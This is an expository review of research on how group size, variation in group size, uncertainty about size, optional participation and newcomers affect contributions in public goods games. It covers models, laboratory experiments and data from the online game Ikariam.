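Janssen, Manning and Udiani (2014) studied groups of 2 to 128 people in *The effect of social preferences on the evolution of cooperation in public good games*. Each person decides whether to contribute based on how they weigh their own earnings against the others' average earnings, and on the share of the others they expect to contribute. They update this expectation, or trust, after each generation. They also copy the weights of more successful people, nearly always from their own group. Groups with more contributors tend to win conflicts and replace the losing groups.

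Cooperation was fairly high in small groups but fell sharply once groups had 16 members, or 32 if people could pay to punish free riders. The fall was much steeper than in an earlier model in which everyone had a fixed strategy. When one person stops contributing, the others lose trust and some of them stop too, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Two other assumptions make cooperation harder in large groups. First, a contribution cost 0.2 and produced 0.5 at every group size, so the multiplier was always 2.5. The MPCR was 1.25 in pairs, so there was no dilemma, but it fell to 0.31 in groups of eight and 0.16 in groups of 16. Second, people in the model also care about the others' average earnings, which one contribution raises less in a larger group. Someone who gives others' earnings the same weight whether ahead or behind will contribute only if this weight is above 1 − MPCR.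 Even without any loss of trust, the weight must be above 0.69 in groups of eight and 0.84 in groups of 16.

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, took a more general approach to repeated games, letting players respond in any way to how often they and the others cooperated in a given number of past rounds. They calculated how likely a randomly drawn strategy that sustains cooperation is to resist every invader that does not, rather than looking for one best strategy. They did the same calculation for strategies that sustain defection.

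In larger groups, fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting strategies passed this test, partly because the multiplier was again constant, so players in larger groups gained more by defecting. Retaliation is also less effective in a larger group. Longer memories helped cooperation, mainly in small groups, because players could respond to occasional defections they would otherwise have forgotten.

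In simulations of a population of ten, players evolved longer memories when they played in pairs, and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played together, defectors remained dominant and players remembered only about two rounds, even after 50,000 generations. Moving from pairs to a group of ten changed both the group's size and its share of the population, because the larger group was the entire population. Stewart and Plotkin show that cooperative strategies can resist invaders in a group of any size if the population is large enough.

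### Why larger groups can do better

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their population always has 12 members, who form new groups at random before each round of a game with no known end. Everyone follows a "contagious" form of GRIM, defecting forever once they have met a defector. Defection therefore spreads through the population until it reaches the person who defected first.

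Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 per round at every group size, and a player who defects gains a fixed extra amount in that round. This gain must be small enough that nobody wants to start defecting, but large enough that people who have met a defector do not go back to cooperating to slow the spread of defection. The table shows both limits for patient players, who value the next round at 90 per cent of the current one.

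| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain that the norm can withstand | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Smallest gain at which people pass defection on | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When someone defects in a pair, only one other person stops cooperating in response, and the defector may not meet another defector for several rounds. In a group of 12, everyone else stops cooperating in the next round. The norm can thus hold under a wider range of payoffs in larger groups. This pattern also held in a public goods version of the game with a constant multiplier.

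Duffy and Xie tested the theory by having each person play with 11 computers programmed to follow the contagious strategy. As predicted, people cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs. But cooperation fell when Duffy and Xie replaced one or five of the computers with people, who could not be sure what the others would do.

### Which assumptions suit people

Stewart and Plotkin found cooperation hardest to sustain when a group includes the whole population, which is where Duffy and Xie found it easiest. The main reason is that the two models define success differently. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, strategies spread by earning more than others, and in a group that includes everybody, a free rider always ends up with more than the contributors, even if retaliation later leaves everyone worse off. Duffy and Xie's players compare their earnings only with what they could have earned by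 cooperating, so retaliation deters them, and faster retaliation deters them more.

People probably do some of both. In the black-box experiments, participants reacted to changes in their own payoffs without knowing what anyone else had earned, which is closer to Duffy and Xie's assumption. But the participants learned to give less, rather than to fear retaliation. Most people are also far more forgiving than the contagious strategy, under which a single mistake would eventually end cooperation throughout the population.

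Duffy and Xie's fixed population also matters, because each player depends on the same 11 people whether they meet one at a time or all at once. A larger group therefore does not add anyone who might defect. The same is true of a club that replaces its small committees with general meetings, but not of one that recruits new members. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, larger groups did add people, and cooperation fell steeply.

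Falling trust has the best experimental support of the assumptions that work against large groups, since people do lower their expectations when others give little. The abrupt collapse in the model of Janssen and colleagues is less realistic, because real players can reduce their contributions gradually and usually revise their expectations only partly. Their assumption that people care about others' average earnings is also doubtful. With a constant MPCR, it gives people no extra reason to contribute in a larger group, yet several experiments found that people contributed more in larger groups.

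## Groups whose size varies

A club that recruits new members changes both its size and its membership. If its members then give less, they may be reacting to the larger group, to the unfamiliar people, or to the kind of person who chose to join. Models and experiments can separate these influences, but most consider only one way that group size can vary.

### Sizes that differ between encounters

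Suppose the multiplier is always 1.6. In a fixed group of five, a player gets back 0.32 for each token contributed. If some groups instead have two members and others have eight, the return is 0.8 in a pair and 0.2 in a group of eight, so a player who is equally likely to be in either gets back 0.50 per token on average.

A player is equally likely to be in a pair or a group of eight only if pairs are four times as common. If the two kinds of group are equally common, eight out of every ten players are in the larger ones, and the average return is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.32 again. Each of the n members of a group gets back r/n per token, and these n returns add up to r whatever the group's size, so the return averaged over all players is the multiplier r divided by the average group size.

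If the MPCR is constant, a token returns the same amount in every group, and variation in size changes nothing.

| | Fixed groups of 5 | Player equally likely to be in a group of 2 or 8 | Groups of 2 and 8 equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the groups | 5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Average size that players experience | 5 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Average return, multiplier constant at 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
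| Average return, MPCR constant at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Peña (2011), in *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games*, compared random and constant group sizes in an evolutionary model of a large population where some people always contribute and the rest never do. In the standard game with a constant multiplier, varying the group size made no difference as long as the average size was the same, for the reason just given.

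But outside the laboratory, the tenth contribution to a public good is often worth either less or more than the first. Peña therefore also studied a game in which the first contributor adds an amount b to the pool, the second adds w × b, the third w² × b, and so on. The members share the pool equally. Suppose b is 15, w is 0.5 and contributing costs 1. In a group of five, the first contributor gets back 3, the second 1.5 and the third only 0.75. With fixed groups of five, the population settles at 48 per cent contributors. By the same formula, it settles at 74 per cent if groups of two and eight are equally common.

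Variation in group size benefits contributors because an extra contribution is worth most when few others have contributed, as in a small group. In a large group it may be worth almost nothing, but its value can't be negative, so the gain in small groups outweighs the loss in large ones. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, the rule that the average of a curved function differs from its value at the average. In this family of games, variation in group size never reduced cooperation, even when later contributions were worth more than earlier ones.

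The results are less clear in other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough to provide the whole benefit to everyone. Peña found that, with an average group size of five, variation in group size increased volunteering if the cost of volunteering was below about a fifth of the benefit, and reduced it if the cost was higher.

### The size of groups and the size that players experience

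A town with one large club and many tiny ones has a small average club, but most of its club members may belong to the large one. Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, call the size of the group that a randomly chosen player is in the experienced group size. Its average is

average group size + variance of group size / average group size

With equal numbers of pairs and groups of eight, the average player is in a group of 5 + 9/5 = 6.8. Making group sizes more unequal puts the average player in a larger group, even if the average group size stays the same. An apparent effect of variation in group size may therefore be an effect of size itself.

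Peña and Nöldeke therefore asked what happens when the group sizes that players experience vary more but keep the same average. In their model, the gain from contributing depends on how many others contribute, but not directly on group size. More variation helps cooperation if a graph of this gain curves upwards, as it does when the gain falls quickly at first and then levels off, and hurts cooperation if the graph curves downwards. Variation has no effect if the graph is a straight line, as in the standard game with a constant MPCR.

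In one example of the volunteer's dilemma, volunteering rose as the group sizes that players experienced became more variable, but fell as the sizes of the groups themselves became more variable. The costs and benefits were the same in both cases, but making the groups themselves more variable in size also moved players into larger groups, where somebody else was more likely to volunteer.

### Groups small enough to remove the dilemma

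Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, report that variation in group size helps cooperation even in the standard game with a constant multiplier. This seems to contradict Peña's result, but they held constant the average group size that players experience, rather than the average size of the groups. They also allowed groups of one, whereas Peña's smallest groups were pairs.

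The table applies their formulas to players who have, on average, five other members in their group. Contributing costs 1, so a player gains by contributing when the average return is above 1.

| Variance in the number of other members | Chance of being alone | Average return, multiplier 4 | Average return, multiplier 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always five others) | 0% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5.25 | 0.8% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
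| 10 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 16.7% | 1.43 | 1.61 |

With a multiplier of 4, contributing loses money in a fixed group of six but makes money on average when group sizes vary widely. Much of this difference comes from people who play alone, who keep their whole multiplied contribution and so face no dilemma. Among players with at least one companion, the average return in the last row is only 0.92 at the same multiplier.

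Broom and colleagues say that variation in group size helps cooperation only by putting some players in groups where contributing is in their own interest, and they do not present it as a new mechanism. In a version where contributors receive nothing back from their own contributions, free riding prevailed however much sizes varied. In games that need a minimum number of contributors, variation could help or hurt cooperation, depending on the payoffs and on how the minimum compared with the average group size.

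### Conditional cooperators in groups of different sizes

The players in all three of these models either contribute or don't, whatever others do, so none of them is a conditional cooperator. Peña and Nöldeke list repeated games with reciprocity among those for which no general conclusion is possible, and say that each case needs its own calculation.

One such calculation uses Boyd and Richerson's strict conditional cooperators, who keep contributing only if everybody contributed in the previous round. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, the multiplier is 1.6 and groups form at random. In groups of five, these players earn more than free riders once they make up about 60 per cent of the population. This threshold falls to 19 per cent if every player is equally likely to spend the ten rounds in a pair or in a group of eight, and to 56 per cent if pairs and groups of eight are equally common.

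Variation in group size helps the strict players in both cases because two of them are enough to keep a pair cooperating throughout. But it helps far less when most people are in the larger groups, where a single free rider ends cooperation.

Real conditional cooperators may be less sensitive to such changes, since their schedules hardly differed between group sizes in the British and Arizona experiments. But neither experiment compared people whose known group size changes from round to round with people whose group size stays the same, and no other study appears to have done so.

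### Not knowing how many others there are

People deciding whether to give to a charity usually don't know how many others are deciding too. Kim (2017), in *Population Uncertainty in Voluntary Contributions of Public Goods*, shows when this uncertainty should make people more generous.

The effect depends on how much an extra token adds to the public good. In Kim's example with diminishing returns, every member of a group earns

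30 × ln(total tokens contributed + 1)

from the public good, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra token therefore earns each member roughly 30 / (total + 1). Suppose that everyone gives one token. In a group of six, an extra token is worth 4.3 to its giver. It is worth 7.5 in a group of three and 3 in a group of nine, so a player who thinks these two sizes equally likely expects 5.25. The possibility of a small group, where one's own contribution matters a great deal, more than makes up for the possibility of a large one.

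A token that the player keeps is worth 10, so even 5.25 is too little to persuade a selfish player to give more than one token. Selfish players should still give slightly more when the size is uncertain. Kim's equations put their contributions at 3.3 per cent of the endowment in groups of six and 4.1 per cent in groups of three or nine. (Kim prints 7.3 per cent for the second figure, which does not solve the equation.)

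In the standard game with a constant MPCR, not knowing the group's size should make no difference to selfish players. It could still matter to people who enjoy giving and enjoy it more when more people benefit. If each additional beneficiary adds less to this enjoyment than the one before, uncertainty should lower their contributions.

With a constant multiplier, which Kim did not test, averaging the MPCR over group sizes again favours giving. If the multiplier is 1.6, the MPCR is 0.27 in a group of six, but the average MPCR for groups of three and nine is 0.36.

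### Kim's experiment

Kim tested these predictions with 156 students in California, who played 20 rounds with ten tokens per round. The computer drew new groups every round. Some students knew that their group had six members. Others knew only that it would have three or nine, with equal probability, and learned which after deciding. Half of the experiment used the public good with diminishing returns, and the other half used the standard game with an MPCR of 0.4.

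| Average contribution | Six members | Three or nine members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, all 20 rounds | 24.0% | 27.6% | 3.6 points |
| Diminishing returns, last ten rounds | 17.0% | 24.4% | 7.4 points |
| Standard game, all 20 rounds | 28.7% | 33.3% | 4.6 points |
| Standard game, last ten rounds | 24.8% | 30.3% | 5.6 points |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Kim concludes that uncertainty raises contributions when returns diminish and has no effect in the standard game.

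The averages support this conclusion less strongly than the significance tests do. Over all 20 rounds, uncertainty about group size raised contributions more in the standard game, where it should not have affected selfish players, than in the game with diminishing returns. In the last ten rounds, the effect was larger with diminishing returns, but only by about two percentage points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people contribute more when they do not know the size of their group, but very little evidence that diminishing returns are the reason.

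The evidence also comes from few independent observations. Each session with reshuffled groups counts as one observation, and the numbers of participants imply only two sessions for each of the four versions. One session with unusually generous participants could account for much of any difference between versions.

The students who did not know their group's size also played in groups whose size changed, with two partners in some rounds and eight in others. What they saw in one round may have affected their decisions in the next. A further version, in which the computer announced the group's size (three or nine) before each decision, would separate the effect of not knowing the size from the effect of the size changing.

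Kim did not ask for contribution schedules or expectations, so the experiment can't show whether conditional cooperators reacted differently from free riders. In principle, a conditional cooperator who matches the average contribution of the others doesn't need to know how many others there are. Uncertainty about group size would affect this player only by changing the average they expect.

The difference matters for a charity that announces how many people have already donated. In Kim's model, the announcement rules out the smallest groups, so the remaining donors have less reason to give. A conditional cooperator may instead decide to contribute because others have. Kim mentions that such herding is possible but did not test it.

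### Optional participation

In the models so far, nobody chooses the size of their group. In an optional public goods game, people can stay out and take a small but certain payoff. Christoph Hauert and colleagues showed in 2002 that this option can keep cooperation going in cycles.

In *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024) simulated a version in which the computer invites a fixed number of people to each game. Those who stay out, called loners, earn 1. The others share a pool, to which each contributor pays 1. Suppose the computer invites five people and the multiplier is 3.5. If every participant contributes, each earns 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, however many take part. The table shows what one of them would earn by free riding instead.

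| Number who take part | Return on one's own contribution | Payoff if everyone contributes | Payoff of a single free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 2.80 |

When nearly everyone takes part and contributes, a free rider earns 2.8, and others begin to copy the free riders. As contributors become rare, the pool shrinks until those who take part earn less than the loners, so more people stay out. The few who still take part are in groups of two or three, where a contribution returns more than it costs. Contributors then become more common, which makes taking part attractive again. The groups grow, and free riding again earns more than contributing.

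Free riders still earn more than contributors within any group that contains both. But contributors can earn more on average across all groups, because each of them adds to their own group's pool.

This cycle depends on changes in group size. As Peña points out, groups alternate between sizes at which the game is a dilemma and sizes at which it isn't. This alternation doesn't occur when sizes vary around a constant average, as they do in Peña's own model. People in the optional game can't choose their partners, because the computer still forms the groups at random.

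Stock and colleagues show that the cycles occur only at some values of the multiplier. With 10,000 players, five invitations per game and little randomness in whom people copied, everyone became a loner when the multiplier was 1. When it was 2.5, contributors, free riders and loners settled into a stable mixture. When it was 3.5, they took turns in the majority, and when it was 6, everyone contributed. A multiplier of 6 removes the dilemma, because a player gains by contributing even in a full group of five.

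With more randomness, three simulations at a multiplier of 3.5 went through several large cycles and then ended with only free riders. If one type happens to disappear at the low point of a cycle, there is nobody of that type left to copy. Cycles lasted longer in larger populations, and took up the most time when the computer invited four people to each game. With eight or 16 invitations, cycles also appeared at higher multipliers, but the simulations reached their final state sooner.

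None of these players is a conditional cooperator. They contribute, free ride or stay out in every game until they copy somebody else.

### Leaving a group without changing its size

When people leave a bad group, they change its membership and usually its size. In models of optional participation, the number of players varies with people's strategies. *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009) keeps that number fixed to study partner choice separately from changes in group size.

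Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021) also keep group size constant in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, which models 200 players in groups of five with a multiplier of 3. Each player inherits or copies two traits, which determine whether they contribute and how many free riders they tolerate. If any member sees more free riders than they tolerate, the group breaks up and its members join new groups at random.

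Contributors can do well under this rule because groups of contributors stay together while groups with free riders keep breaking up. In simulations where players sometimes made mistakes, the most successful players contributed and tolerated one free rider. Cooperation fell as attachment to the group made players more willing to tolerate free riding. With the strongest attachment, only about 10 per cent of players contributed.

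Cooperation rose with a different kind of loyalty, in which dissatisfied players stayed if the previous round had been satisfactory. The benefit was clearest when mistakes were common. For example, if each player makes a mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, a group of five contributors who tolerate no free riding will last about four rounds on average, but about 24 if they leave only after two bad rounds in a row.

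Qu and colleagues show that changing partners can support cooperation even when group size stays the same. Their players respond to others only by leaving, and those who stay don't change whether they contribute. In a laboratory group with fixed membership, by contrast, a conditional cooperator can respond only by giving less.

### Newcomers in an online game

The largest body of evidence on people who join and leave comes from Ikariam, an online strategy game in which up to 17 players share an island. Players can spend their resources on their own towns or on a shared sawmill, which supplies wood faster to everyone there as it receives more contributions. An additional player does not reduce what the others can take, so the sawmill resembles a public good with a constant MPCR more than one with a constant multiplier.

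In *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022) studied about 1.5 million contribution decisions by 135,000 players in 11,300 groups over roughly a year. They divided the year into two-week periods and counted players as newcomers during their first period on an island. Incumbents, the players already there, could neither choose nor expel newcomers.

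Contributions were lower where more people had just arrived, and the number of newcomers mattered much more than the size of the group. When Otten and colleagues followed the same groups over time, each additional newcomer was associated with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in the group's average contribution. With the number of newcomers unchanged, each additional member was associated with a fall of only 0.3 points.

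Most of the fall came from the newcomers' behaviour. The incumbents gave only about 0.3 points less for each newcomer. Because players often had towns on several islands, Otten and colleagues could also compare the same players in both roles. On average, players gave 14 per cent of their available resources as newcomers and 32 per cent as incumbents. After ten periods on an island, they gave about 40 per cent.

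This comparison rules out the simplest kind of self-selection, in which less generous people move more often, but players may still stay longest on the islands they care about most and invest more in them from the start. Newcomers also had smaller towns and so less to gain from extra wood. When Otten and colleagues accounted for town size, the gap between newcomers and incumbents fell from 18 to 9 points.

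Departures also help separate the effect of group size from the effect of new members, since they shrink the group without bringing in anyone new. Over the whole year, islands with many arrivals also had many departures, with a correlation of 0.97. Within shorter periods this correlation was weaker, and lower contributions were associated mainly with arrivals.

### Whether the newcomers learn to match

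The longer players had been on an island, the closer their contributions were to those of the other members. The correlation was 0.13 for newcomers and 0.21 for incumbents. Otten and colleagues think this is because newcomers gradually learn the group's norm. They found little evidence that newcomers brought norms with them from other islands. Newcomers who already knew some of the incumbents gave hardly any more than those who did not.

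A conditional cooperator would also move towards what the others give, but Otten and colleagues did not measure anyone's schedule. Both correlations are low, and people on the same island share other circumstances that could affect their contributions, such as how much they must contribute to improve the sawmill further. Earlier studies of Ikariam found players whose contributions fitted conditional cooperation, alongside free riders and people who gave a lot whatever others did.

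Newcomers can also lower performance when the group stays the same size. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* (McCarter and Sheremeta, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups of four played a coordination game, where people do best by choosing the same action as the others. Newcomers then replaced two members of each group, and trust and performance both fell. Telling the old members about the newcomers' past performance reduced the damage, but only if the newcomers also learned about the old members. A coordination game has no temptation to free ride, so the result supports the role of expectations more than any particular account of contributions.

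### Adding members gradually

Adding conditional cooperators to a group gradually may delay a fall in contributions without preventing it. Suppose that four exact matchers each give 20 tokens, that four more matchers who would start at 8 are waiting to join, and that everyone expects the others to repeat their last contributions. If all four join at once, the group will converge on the average of 14. If they join one at a time, contributions will fall from 20 to 17.6, then to 16, and eventually to the same 14.

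If newcomers instead see what the incumbents give before they first decide, each gives 20 at once, and the group can keep growing without any fall in contributions, as long as only matchers join. On this reasoning, gradual growth helps by letting newcomers observe the group's behaviour, and does not help if they decide without seeing it. A newcomer who free rides whatever the others do will still pull contributions down.

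Groups that can refuse or expel people who give little can also raise their average contribution without anyone changing how they respond to others. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) and Charness and Yang (2014), among others, have studied groups whose members had some say in who belonged. Size, membership and self-selection can change together in these groups, so higher contributions there do not show that a changing number of members encourages people to give.

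People's ability to avoid free riders probably explains why moving between groups appears to help cooperation in some studies and harm it in others. Otten and colleagues note that network experiments generally find more cooperation when people can cut ties with those who don't cooperate. In Ikariam, leaving an island was difficult and residents couldn't control who arrived, much as in a neighbourhood or a workplace. To isolate the effect of group size, an experimenter could add one member to some groups and replace one member in others, choosing all newcomers at random. Measuring everyone's contribution schedule beforehand would then show whether conditional cooperators respond to the extra person or only to what that person gives.
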